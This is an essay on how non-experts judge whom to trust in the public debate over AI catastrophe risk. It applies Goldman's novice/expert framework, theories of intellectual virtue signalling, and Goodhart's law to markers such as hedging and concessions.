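# Performed and Gamed Signs of Intellectual Virtue in the Public Debate on AI Risk

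## How non-experts decide whom to trust on AI risk

The debate about AI risk concerns whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers, executives, campaigners and politicians conduct much of it in newspapers, on podcasts and on social media. Its central questions are technical: how machine learning systems come to have goals, how capable they will become, and whether their makers will be able to correct them when something goes wrong. Most listeners cannot answer these questions and have to rely on people who say they can. They can judge those people partly by how they appear to think. Someone who describes an opponent's view fairly or admits a mistake shows signs of what philosophers call intellectual virtues, habits of mind such as open-mindedness and humility that help a person arrive at the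 truth. But a speaker can show these signs without having the habits, sometimes without noticing and sometimes because audiences reward the signs.

In September 2026, the debate caught the attention of many non-experts, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) noted. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that it and its rival OpenAI, where he had previously worked, were racing to build systems they could not fully control. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. A newcomer who looked further would have found that experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) illustrates how widely with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI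 safety and puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, who thinks it is effectively zero.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave the standard description of the problem a novice faces when two people who both claim expertise contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them to judge the two, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. Goldman compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and must weigh two eyewitnesses. The juror can find out whether each witness was at the scene, and how well each one sees, without knowing who committed the crime. Goldman asked whether a novice can run similar checks on someone whose authority rests on specialist knowledge.

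He proposed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track record. He thought these gave novices some help but no general procedure. Neil Levy (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that in lasting disputes a novice needs expert knowledge to apply any of the five properly. His main cases are climate change and COVID-19, and AI catastrophe is in several ways a harder case than either.

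### Goldman's five sources, applied to AI catastrophe

Non-experts can start by assessing the arguments. Goldman called a statement *exoteric* if an outsider can check it and *esoteric* if only an expert can, and he noted that an outsider may understand every word of an esoteric statement. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the goals specified in training will stop being the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, according to the summary in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. An outsider can follow this claim but can't check it, and specialists disagree about whether it is true.

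Goldman thought novices could still use arguments indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, a novice may infer that the first knows more, even without being able to judge the answers. He called this dialectical superiority, but he was cautious about it because coaching and polish can give the same impression. He also cited the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. In debates about AI catastrophe, many of the answers are also conjectures about systems nobody has built, so even an expert in the audience may be unable to tell which objections have been answered.

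Agreement among experts looks more promising, and here Goldman did some arithmetic. Let H be the hypothesis that advanced AI will probably escape human control. An expert's belief in H supports H to the extent that the expert is more likely to believe it if it is true than if it is false. Say, with invented figures, that the first expert would believe H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The ratio is 2, and the listener should double the odds on H. When a second expert agrees, the listener multiplies by a further ratio:

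P(second believes H, given that the first does and H is true) / P(second believes H, given that the first does and H is false)

If the second expert worked from separate evidence, this ratio might also be 2, and the two experts together would raise the odds on H fourfold. If the second expert follows the first nine times out of ten whether H is true or false, the ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the agreement leaves the odds unchanged. A guru and a thousand obedient followers therefore count as one opinion. Goldman thought milder forms of dependence very common, since people in one field tend to draw on the same few predecessors. A novice who counts the signatures under an open letter on AI cannot see how many of the signatories worked the matter out for themselves.

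A non-expert who counts expert opinions on AI risk will find them divided. The best recent figures come from AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, gives the main results. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 percent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and according to AI Impacts, the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading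 AI companies.

These numbers make it hard to maintain that only cranks worry about extinction, or that experts in the field agree it is coming. But a novice can't tell from them whether to believe 2 percent or 30. The experts also aren't all answering the same question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many give no timeframe, and that one expert may use "doom" to mean extinction while another means permanent disempowerment.

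A novice who relies on the views of other interested people may do worse than one with no guide at all. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of existential risk from AI of 50.5 percent beforehand, compared with 16.2 percent among researchers who had answered a closely similar question in 2023. The audience was self-selected, which probably explains much of the gap. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012) that ordinary citizens can reliably assess a consensus of trustworthy scientists, using global warming as her example, but her method works only where there is a consensus.

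Credentials, Goldman's third source, are a form of agreement too, because the people who award them certify that a candidate has mastered what they regard as basic. Credentials can help a listener rule out an outright impostor, but not choose between Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Hinton's estimate of the risk at 10 to 20 percent and Bengio's at 20 percent, while LeCun's is effectively zero.

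People also dispute which credentials count. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. The sceptics may not have encountered the arguments, or people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to read about it. A non-expert would need to know which explanation is right to judge whether a background in AI safety makes an expert better informed or just more committed to the view that AI is dangerous.

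Goldman relied on common sense to deal with experts' interests and biases. If only one of two experts has a reason to distort the truth, a non-expert should trust the other. He cited a 1999 comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The rule requires an expert without a stake, and the AI debate has few. People who build AI for a living have a reason to think it is safe, and organisations founded to reduce its risks need donors who believe those risks are real.

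It is not even clear which way company leaders are biased. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the field's nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 percent while their companies kept building. A listener can take such a figure as an admission against interest, because it invites regulation, or as advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful. Coxon insisted as he was leaving that the fear among AI developers was "not a marketing stunt". Levy's general point applies here: each side accuses the other of corrupt incentives, and it takes knowledge of the field to say whose incentives do more damage.

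That leaves the expert's track record, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. A claim that only an expert can assess today may be one that anybody can assess later. His example was a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it does. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy.

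No one has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes correctly, because none has occurred, and after an extinction no one would be left to check the forecasts. A forecast of a 10 percent chance over a decade is compatible with either outcome. In a BBC interview the week Coxon resigned, Hinton called that figure not unreasonable and also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", because people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are.

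Forecasts of AI progress can be checked sooner, but experts' answers have changed a great deal. In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The latest estimate for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098. A person could also be right about the pace of progress and wrong about whether it ends in disaster. Levy observes that disputes tend not to last when a track record is clear enough for outsiders to judge.

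### Judging how an expert behaves

In 2005, the philosopher David Matheson added two suggestions to Goldman's list. The first is to look at how well experts combine separate findings into an answer. The second is to look at whether they seriously consider opposing positions and inconvenient evidence, and whether they admit past mistakes. Matheson described the second as a kind of moral superiority, though philosophers now usually discuss the qualities he had in mind, open-mindedness and humility, as intellectual virtues. These qualities matter because people are unlikely to discover they are wrong if they never take alternatives seriously, or to learn from mistakes they cannot admit.

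A listener with no technical knowledge can apply much of this. Suppose a journalist asks two researchers about forecasts they made in 2023 that turned out wrong. One says what she expected, what happened instead and what she has since changed her mind about. The other says people misunderstood him, though his original words are archived and can be checked. In Goldman's terms, much of an expert's conduct is exoteric, meaning here that people can judge it without understanding neural networks.

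Listeners can also judge a speaker's conduct when other evidence runs out. They can observe it today, without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. It may differ between two winners of the same prize, and it does not depend on a consensus. A speaker with a great deal of money at stake can still answer an objection directly or dodge it in public. AI risk therefore pushes audiences towards judging character more strongly than a dispute about eclipses would. This is an inference from the nature of the problem, and it does not show how many listeners actually judge speakers this way.

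Levy's complaint also partly applies to Matheson's proposal. A listener can tell that a speaker has described the other side's view, but needs some knowledge of that side to judge whether the description was fair or the speaker picked a weak opponent. Likewise, the mistake a speaker admits may be the one that mattered or a trivial one. Critics of the approach go further and argue that people without expertise often give a more impressive performance than experts do.

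### Markers, and what makes one informative

A *marker* is something observable in what a person says or does that an audience takes, rightly or wrongly, as evidence of good thinking. Four markers matter particularly in arguments about AI risk, and I introduce each with an invented sentence.

Steelmanning is answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if the opponent didn't make it. A speaker who thinks the danger is high might say, "The best argument against me is that small failures will teach companies to prevent large ones, but I doubt they will have enough small ones to learn from." Speakers can state uncertainty as a range, such as "I'd put the risk at 5 percent, but I can see how a sensible person gets to 1 or to 20." A concession grants the other side a point, as when a sceptic says, "I told you these systems would never plan over several days. They now do, and I'm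 more worried than I was." A prediction commits the speaker to a claim about the future, such as "No AI system will cause more than a hundred deaths in a single incident before 2031."

Each of these signs is informative only if it is more common among careful thinkers than among careless ones. Suppose that half of all speakers are careful, and that 60 percent of the careful ones and 20 percent of the careless ones concede a point in a typical debate. A concession is then three times as likely to come from a careful speaker as from a careless one, so a listener who hears one can raise the probability that the speaker is careful from 50 to 75 percent. A speaker who concedes nothing has a one in three chance of being careful, because 40 percent of careful speakers and 80 percent of careless ones concede nothing.

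How much a listener can learn from a speaker's habit depends only on the ratio of its frequency among careful speakers to its frequency among careless ones. If nine in ten speakers in both groups say "I could be wrong", a listener learns nothing from hearing it. If 5 percent of careful speakers and 0.5 percent of careless ones have a habit, observing it multiplies the odds that a speaker is careful by ten, even though nearly all careful speakers lack it. The ratio falls when careless speakers adopt the habit because it impresses audiences.

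Several signs of intellectual virtue together can be weaker evidence than they seem. If a speaker steelmans opposing views and also hedges, the hedging adds evidence only if careful steelmanners hedge more often than careless ones. If people pick up both habits together as one way of speaking, a listener who counts them separately counts the same evidence twice. These signs are also more directly evidence about the speaker than about the claim. To infer that a careful thinker is probably right, a listener has to assume that careful thinkers on this subject tend to reach the truth, but some careful thinkers may put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1 percent and others at 50 percent.

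## What it means to perform an intellectual virtue

Four hypothetical researchers on a panel about AI risk each finish by saying, "I could be wrong about this." Ruth keeps a list of findings that would change her mind, and she has changed her mind twice. Ines does the same and also hopes the audience will admire her for it. Tomas picked up the phrase from his colleagues. He thinks of himself as open to correction, but no objection has changed his mind in ten years. Victor knows he has never changed his mind and uses the phrase because podcast hosts like it.

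Tomas and Victor perform humility, but Ruth and Ines don't. A *performed marker* is one that a speaker displays without having the habit of thought that audiences take it to show, whether or not the speaker knows the habit is missing. Victor's marker is also *gamed*, because he displays it deliberately to win the audience's approval. Ines wants the same approval, but she has the habit that the audience infers from her marker.

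None of the four is lying. A lie is an assertion the speaker believes to be false, and all of them could indeed be wrong. Performers sometimes lie, for instance by claiming to have read a book they have only seen reviewed. More often their words are true but the audience wrongly infers the habit from them, so checking the words won't expose the performers. Performance isn't the same as self-deception either. Victor has no illusions about himself. Tomas may be deceiving himself, if he has noticed signs of his own stubbornness and explained them away, but he may also never have looked for them.

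Fanciullo and Hill's *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?* sorts people who show off their moral commitments by how sincere they are. A whole-hearted grandstander wants recognition but believes in the cause, a half-hearted one has no strong view of it, and a cold-hearted one doesn't believe in it at all. Someone who changes a profile picture to support Black Lives Matter could be any of these, or could have no wish to impress anyone. Intellectual virtues add a complication, because someone can believe whole-heartedly in a virtue such as open-mindedness, and defend it in any company, without having it.

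### Levy's instant experts

The term "intellectual virtue signalling" comes from Neil Levy, who defines it in *Intellectual Virtue Signalling* (2023) as advertising one's supposed intellectual virtues in order to gain status. Signalling overlaps with performance, but it requires a status-seeking motive, which Tomas may lack, and a signaller may really have the virtue on display, as Ines does.

Levy's main example is social media after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. People who, as far as he could recall, had never mentioned either country wrote at length about Putin's motives and Russian military doctrine. They often rejected the mainstream view, and some added that everything had happened as they predicted. He had seen the same thing at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people posted their own analyses within days or even hours of the news. Levy calls these people instant experts. He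 grants that they may summarise real experts well and occasionally contribute a new idea.

Intellectual virtue signalling is harder to spot than moral virtue signalling. Moral signals tend to be short, like a slogan or a bumper sticker, and nobody mistakes them for arguments. Levy expects intellectual signals to be long, because making a complicated argument demonstrates intelligence, while a slogan can only claim it. He compares this to a gazelle leaping high in the air near a predator. The leap takes athletic ability, so the predator has good reason to believe the gazelle is athletic.

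Levy also predicts which virtues a signaller will choose to display. Instant experts have to be quick, because other people soon voice the obvious opinions. Disagreeing with the mainstream helps them, since readers can get the mainstream view anywhere and disagreement looks like independence and courage. Humility should work poorly as a signal, because it is hard to display and directs attention to the people the speaker defers to.

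Levy therefore argues that we should suspect signalling when people without relevant expertise comment quickly and at length on one fashionable topic after another, and suspect it more strongly when they take contrarian positions on unrelated subjects. Relevant expertise reduces the suspicion. An economist can reasonably discuss lockdowns, sanctions and the cost of climate policy if she mostly keeps to the economics. Levy is only moderately confident in the method and expects it to miss many signallers, including real experts who want attention.

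In the AI debate, the warning sign would identify a commentator who offered theories about the pandemic in 2020, the war in 2022 and human extinction the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It is much less useful for judging people who have worked on AI for decades and talk about little else. Contrarians are also hard to identify, because a contrarian rejects the mainstream view, and experts disagree so widely about AI that people at both ends of the debate can claim to be doing that.

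### How signals depend on the audience

Levy's prediction about humility may fail where audiences have learned to admire it. In *Epistemic Virtue Signaling and the Double Bind of Testimonial Injustice*, Catharine Saint-Croix (2025) explains why with the idea of a reference network, the people whose opinions matter to someone making a decision. Members of a network share norms about how a good thinker behaves. A badge reading "Vaccines work!" improves the wearer's reputation among people who respect scientific consensus but harms it in an anti-vaccine group. Signallers appeal to whatever norms they think their network accepts, and these norms may have little to do with thinking well. A writer on AI can therefore gain status by hedging if readers expect probabilities and caveats, or by refusing to hedge if they like plain speaking.

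Saint-Croix distinguishes propositional signalling, in which speakers rely on the content of what they convey, from demonstrative signalling, in which they rely on how they behave. The badge is propositional, and so is the phrase "I used to be a skeptic, but...", which people often use in stories about the paranormal to present themselves as following the evidence. Saint-Croix cites a 2014 study by Stone, who found that the phrase made a paranormal explanation more believable, provided that listeners weren't suspicious of the speaker's reasons for using it. Her examples of demonstrative signalling include technical vocabulary, a prestigious accent and a lab coat. She treats propositional signalling as a subset of demonstrative signalling, though, because making a statement is also a way of behaving.

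In a discussion of AI risk, people can signal intellectual virtue through what they say about themselves or through how they act. "I used to think this was science fiction" and "I used to lose sleep over this" both present the speaker as someone who has changed her mind, though they support opposite conclusions. A speaker who pauses before answering and then says "maybe 7 percent" shows care through her manner. Demonstrative signals like this require the speaker to do something, but they are weak evidence of a virtue if someone without it could do the same thing, just as anyone can buy a lab coat. Writing one of Levy's long threads takes some intelligence, but a closed-minded person could still do it, because open-mindedness depends partly on what the author does after somebody posts a good reply.

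Saint-Croix thinks signalling is often useful. When she uses woodworking jargon in a hardware store, the clerk can tell that she doesn't need sandpaper explained to her. Similarly, a machine learning researcher might use a technical term early in a phone call so that the journalist knows how advanced the questions can be.

### Pretended humility

In *False Intellectual Humility*, Hazlett analyses intellectual humility, the virtue that Levy expected signallers to neglect. He defines it as excellence in attributing intellectual weakness to oneself, which means doing so at the right time and in the right way. Arrogant people do it too little and servile people too much. False intellectual humility is pretended humility that conceals arrogance. The concealment can fail, and it can be unintentional, because arrogant people often don't know they are arrogant. The pretence can also be unconscious.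 Tomas may therefore be falsely humble in Hazlett's sense if he ignores objections because he thinks too highly of his own judgement. If he ignores them out of laziness, he is performing humility without concealing any arrogance.

Many of Hazlett's examples are people who profess doubt when they have made up their minds. In 2008 Hillary Clinton said that there was no basis for the claim that Barack Obama was a Muslim, "as far as I know". Hazlett says she knew full well that he wasn't, but implied by hedging that she was not quite sure. He makes a similar point about climate change "sceptics". They say that nobody can be certain, but instead of suspending judgement as real sceptics would, they believe that human activity is not changing the climate.

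A listener can check whether a speaker's professed ignorance applies in both directions. Suppose someone says that nobody can predict what future AI systems will do, and then that fears of catastrophe are groundless. If the first claim is true, he can't rule out a catastrophe. A pessimist makes the same mistake by saying that nobody understands these systems and then treating their hostility as settled.

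The check works less well when the speaker is recommending a policy, because people often have to act without knowing what will happen. Someone who is truly unsure whether AI is dangerous may support strict rules because the possible loss is large, or oppose them because they would certainly have costs but might not bring benefits. Hazlett overlooks this when he discusses people who rejected economists' warnings and voted for Britain to leave the European Union. He argues that they must have believed leaving would do no economic harm, since merely doubting the economists would not particularly support voting Leave. But a voter could have had no opinion about the economic effects and voted Leave for other reasons.

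Hazlett's charge of arrogance is also harder to make in the AI debate. He calls climate change deniers arrogant because they prefer their own methods to those behind an overwhelming scientific consensus. Experts have reached no such consensus about AI catastrophe, so speakers may feign doubt without being arrogant in disagreeing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's test of humility doesn't require a consensus, because it depends on what people do to prepare for their own errors.

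### How strong a wish for recognition?

Philosophers who define signalling by its motive have to say how strong the motive must be, since most people who speak in public would like others to think well of them. Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke proposed that a speaker is engaged in moral grandstanding only if she would be disappointed to learn that nobody came to think well of her moral qualities. Fanciullo and Hill adopt this test. Levy objects that it would apply to almost every valuable contribution to public debate, because contributors would also be disappointed if nobody recognised their virtues.

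The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris raised a different objection in 2024, that people's disappointment depends on what they expected as well as what they wanted. Someone with a lottery ticket may badly want to win but not be disappointed to lose. Similarly, a speaker facing a hostile crowd may be desperate to impress it but take failure calmly.

Harris discusses two alternatives. Evan Westra has suggested that people are signalling when they want recognition more than they want to contribute to the discussion. Under the other alternative, people are signalling only if they would have kept quiet without the wish for recognition.

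These two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to publish an admission that one of her forecasts was wrong, and we assign invented weights to her reasons. The effort and embarrassment count for 5 against publishing, while her wish to inform readers counts for 4 in favour and her wish for admiration counts for 3. The reasons in favour total 7, so she publishes. Her wish to inform is stronger than her wish for admiration, so she isn't signalling by Westra's test. But she is signalling by the difference-making test, because without the wish for admiration she would have had only 4 in favour against 5, and would not have published.

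Now suppose that the effort and embarrassment count for 2, her wish to inform for 3 and her wish for admiration for 6. Her wish for admiration is now the dominant motive, but she would have published without it. She is signalling by Westra's test but not by the difference-making test. In both cases, whether a cool reception would disappoint her depends on what she expected.

Harris doesn't choose between the tests, but he leans towards a demanding one because under a weak one signalling would be everywhere. He admits that he might be signalling in his own article. Saint-Croix accepts a weaker test. On her account, the motive need not be dominant, or even known to the speaker, and having it doesn't suggest that the speaker is insincere.

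An audience can't apply any of these tests directly. Flowerree and Satta point out in *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse* that nothing about the content or presentation of a statement identifies it as grandstanding, so an observer has to work out the speaker's motives. The researcher with the failed forecast might publish the same words in both cases above. For someone deciding how far to trust her, her motives matter less than whether she regularly corrects her mistakes. They matter mainly because they may affect what she does when nobody is watching. Defining performance by the missing habit is also practical, because habits leave traces in old forecasts, later revisions and replies to critics.

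### Harris's argument that displays mislead

Harris is mainly interested in what displays of virtue do to audiences. He argues that non-experts who rely on them will tend to trust the wrong people, and his argument has three premises:

1. Non-experts treat displays of open-mindedness, humility and independent thinking as signs that a speaker is reliable.
2. Unreliable speakers put on these displays easily and often.
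3. Real experts often don't put them on, and can seem to have the opposite vices.

Harris's main examples of unreliable speakers are people who promote conspiracy theories. They refuse to take official accounts for granted, consider possibilities that others dismiss, challenge scientists to debates and tell everyone to do their own research. Harris doubts that this reflects how they really think. He cites one study that found a negative correlation between open-mindedness and belief in conspiracy theories, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. Another study found that conspiracy theorists treat other people's judgements as evidence much as everyone else does.

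Experts can have good reasons for behavior that looks closed-minded. Evolutionary biologists often refuse to debate creationists and discourage others from doing so, and many scientists tell the public to "trust the science" instead of thinking for itself. A creationist who challenges a biologist to a debate therefore looks open-minded, and makes a biologist who declines look afraid of the argument.

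Harris needs the premise about experts to show that displays are misleading, not merely uninformative. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 percent of cranks and 20 percent of experts would accept any invitation to debate. If a listener initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to be either, seeing the speaker accept should lower the listener's estimate of the chance that the speaker is an expert from 50 percent to 20 percent.

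Experts could try to display more virtue, but Harris thinks this would usually backfire. If they pretended to value independent thinking by publishing data without interpreting it, the public might trust them more but would learn little from them. If they really considered every unorthodox idea, and repeated their colleagues' research instead of relying on it, they would waste time and some would reach wrong conclusions. Harris adds that a scientific community may even benefit from closed-minded and arrogant members, because scientists divide the work and can together explore a range of reasonable ideas thoroughly, even if each is stubborn about one.

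### Testing the argument on AI risk

Harris finds it plausible that non-experts use displays of virtue, but he doesn't measure how much. The study of "I used to be a skeptic" suggests that a single phrase can influence listeners, at least when the subject is the paranormal. Saint-Croix says researchers have not yet studied intellectual signalling directly in broader settings. People listening to arguments about AI probably respond to such displays too, but this evidence doesn't show how strongly.

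The premise that unreliable speakers can easily display virtue holds for the AI risk debate, since anyone can say "I could be wrong" or offer to debate all comers. But Harris can identify his unreliable speakers, creationists and flat-Earthers, because they reject things that scientists know. That test doesn't work in the AI debate, where Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both real experts and at least one of them must be badly wrong about the risk. Either would still be an expert if he performed humility, so showing that a speaker in this debate is performing doesn't show that the speaker is an impostor.

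The claim that experts look closed-minded because they refuse fruitless debates fits AI risk worst. A biologist can decline to debate a creationist because biologists have settled the question. LeCun, who is confident, and Yoshua Bengio, who is worried, can't dismiss each other's views on that ground. A researcher who treats the whole opposing camp as cranks is claiming a consensus that doesn't exist, and an audience can fairly count this against her.

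Part of the premise still holds, though. Researchers often hear the same beginners' questions, such as why people couldn't simply switch off a dangerous system, and may answer curtly or not at all. A safety researcher might grow impatient even with distinguished colleagues, given the survey that found many AI experts unfamiliar with the central ideas of AI safety. A scientist who spends ten years on one unpopular method of controlling AI may look dogmatic and still be useful to the field. Harris's argument also fully applies to claims about AI that no informed person on either side accepts.

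Refusing to engage is thus probably a worse sign in an AI risk researcher than in a biologist approached by a creationist. But willingness to engage isn't necessarily a good sign, because both careful and careless speakers may have learned to show it.

Harris ends with two possible responses. The more pessimistic is to stop judging individual experts by their virtues, and to teach people how scientists can reach a trustworthy consensus in spite of their vices. This doesn't help where there is no consensus. The more optimistic is to teach people to understand the virtues better. An open-minded person doesn't have to take every idea seriously, only those that are plausible enough, and an independent thinker may rely on other people if she chooses them well. Most of us have learned that a used-car salesman's friendliness is poor evidence of his character, and Harris thinks people could learn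 to view showy offers to debate in the same way.

A listener may need to know the subject to judge which ideas are plausible enough to consider. In the AI debate, the standing of the people who hold a view can partly substitute for that knowledge. Even the most selective open-minded person ought to consider a view held by winners of the field's highest award. But eminent people also make bad arguments, and an expert may be right to ignore one from Hinton or LeCun.

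### The accusation of performance

People who learn to distrust displays of virtue also learn a new way to dismiss someone, by saying "you're only performing". The accusation is easy to make and already familiar in moral arguments. Levy's *Is Virtue Signalling a Perversion of Morality?* gives several examples, including the journalist Piers Morgan's description of the actress Jameela Jamil as a "pathetic virtue-signalling twerp" and Bjorn Lomborg's claim that vegetarianism is virtue signalling. Levy describes the accusation as a charge of a kind of hypocrisy. Even when the charge is fair, it doesn't answer the argument. A vegetarian may want admiration and still be right about meat, and a researcher's wish for applause doesn't show that her estimate of AI risk is too high or too low.

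A critic can accuse a speaker of performing intellectual virtue whatever she does. The critic can say she is posing as humble if she hedges, posing as brave if she speaks bluntly, and trying to gain credibility if she concedes a point. If the critic would have complained in every case, the audience learns nothing about the speaker from the complaint. Complaining may also make the critic look good at seeing through people, which is a kind of intellectual virtue.

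Flowerree and Satta argue that people can't reliably recognise grandstanding, so someone who judges that others are doing it is usually unjustified and is failing to show proper intellectual humility. Their argument is about motives. The charge that a speaker lacks a habit is easier to support, but it still needs evidence. To show that Tomas's humility is a performance, a critic would need to find serious objections he had promised to consider and show that he never considered them.

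Some people have more to fear from the accusation than others. Saint-Croix discusses people who face what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, where listeners give a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. Saint-Croix's example is Reina, the only woman in a university programming class, who notices a mistake in the professor's algorithm. She fears that her classmates and professor will ignore her if she simply points it out, so she lowers her voice, uses technical jargon and adds a few remarks that she thinks will mark her as an insider. Saint-Croix calls this defensive signalling.

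Signaling also carries risks. A slip as small as saying RAM instead of ROM could confirm the class's prejudice, and people who already doubt Reina may be watching for signs that she is trying to impress them. If they notice any, they may trust her even less than if she had spoken plainly. She is in a double bind because she risks her credibility whether she signals or not, and the algorithm is wrong in either case. A junior researcher who questions a famous colleague's claims about AI safety could be in the same position, particularly if she doesn't look or sound the way the audience expects an expert to. An accusation of posturing might end her part in the discussion, while her famous colleague could ignore it.

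Saint-Croix finds a real case in interviews that Altman and colleagues conducted with women of colour about their care during pregnancy and birth. One woman said people treated her differently once they realised she had gone to the University of California, Berkeley. She admitted that part of her mentioned it on purpose, and that this made her feel "a little bit bad". What she told her carers was true, and she sought their approval because she needed it to get proper treatment.

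Greater suspicion might not catch the right people. Saint-Croix cites hiring research by Roulin and colleagues, who found that employers thought less of candidates they noticed trying to make a good impression, and noticed honest attempts more readily than deceptive ones. She cautions that this may not hold for intellectual signalling in general. If it does, audiences watching for performers will catch people like Ines more often than people like Victor.

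## Why a marker loses information once it is rewarded

One Victor on a panel does little harm, but trouble starts when hosts prefer guests who say "I could be wrong" and would-be guests notice.

In a hypothetical group of 100 commentators on AI risk, 40 are careful thinkers and 60 are careless. At first nobody pays much attention to *hedges*, words or phrases such as "may" or "I could be wrong" that weaken a speaker's commitment to a claim. Careful commentators hedge because they can see the gaps in their evidence, and 80 percent of them (32 people) do so. Only 20 percent of the careless ones (12 people) hedge. Of the 44 people who hedge, 32 are careful, so hearing a hedge raises the probability that the speaker is careful from 40 percent to 32/44, or about 73 percent.

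Then editors and podcast hosts notice this and start favouring people who hedge. The share of careful commentators who hedge rises to 90 percent, or 36 people, and the share of careless ones to 75 percent, or 45 people. The probability that someone who hedges is careful is now 36/81, or 44 percent. Hearing a hedge therefore raises a listener's estimate that the speaker is careful by only four percentage points, down from 33.

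The harm falls on listeners who still rely on the old pattern, even though nobody in this example has become a worse thinker. Listeners who labeled every hedger careful and everyone else careless used to be right about 80 of the 100 commentators (32 careful hedgers and 48 careless non-hedgers). With the same rule, they are now right about 51. If they ignored hedges and called everybody careless, they would be right about 60.

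After the change, hedging does little to show that a speaker is careful, but leaving out the hedge still counts against them. Of the 19 commentators who don't hedge, four are careful, or 21 percent. These figures are invented, and only field evidence can show how much information real markers lose.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the example above, the hedge became a target and a much worse measure, though it still carried a little information.

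Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Each involves a goal, which is what somebody wants, and a proxy, which is what that person can measure. For an audience deciding whom to trust, the goal is careful thinking and the proxy is a marker. Garrabrant had already described the four mechanisms in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using the example of basketball players, where the goal is ability and the proxy is height.

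*Regressional* Goodhart can happen without anyone behaving badly. A proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest score is picking partly for noise. Garrabrant's example is that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be a worse basketball player than the best player, who is only 6′3″. A podcast host who rates guests by how careful they sound will give some of the top ratings to people who had slept well or drew an easy question. If noise varies as much as real carefulness does, and both follow a bell curve, a guest who sounds 20 points more careful than average is on average only 10 points more careful. The host should still invite the top scorer, but expect less carefulness than the score suggests. Garrabrant considers this variant the most benign and the hardest to avoid.

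One reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this error comes with any imperfect measure and is not what Goodhart's law is about. The objection seems right for rewarded markers, because the host would make the same mistake even if no guest ever learned what the host liked.

The damage from noise depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same simple model, in which the measure is the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the effect is weak. But if it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that very large errors are more common than very large merits, then among the highest scores a higher measure goes with a *lower* value of the goal. For commentators, this would mean that the person who displays the most humility in the debate is probably less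 careful than someone ranked a few places lower. This could happen if a few people display more humility than anyone's thinking could justify. But a rewarded marker may only become weaker, without ever becoming a sign of less careful thinking.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy goes outside the range in which it used to work. Height can indicate athletic ability, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8′11″ and needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, ordinary commentators who hedge their shakiest claims are probably more careful than those who hedge nothing, but a commentator who hedges everything may not be careful at all. The sentence "It may be that some systems could, under certain conditions, arguably pose risks of various kinds" is too vague to be wrong, and its author may not have thought about AI at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolating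 and extremal Goodhart to extrapolating, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. Garrabrant's remedy is to choose a value of the proxy that is high but not extreme.

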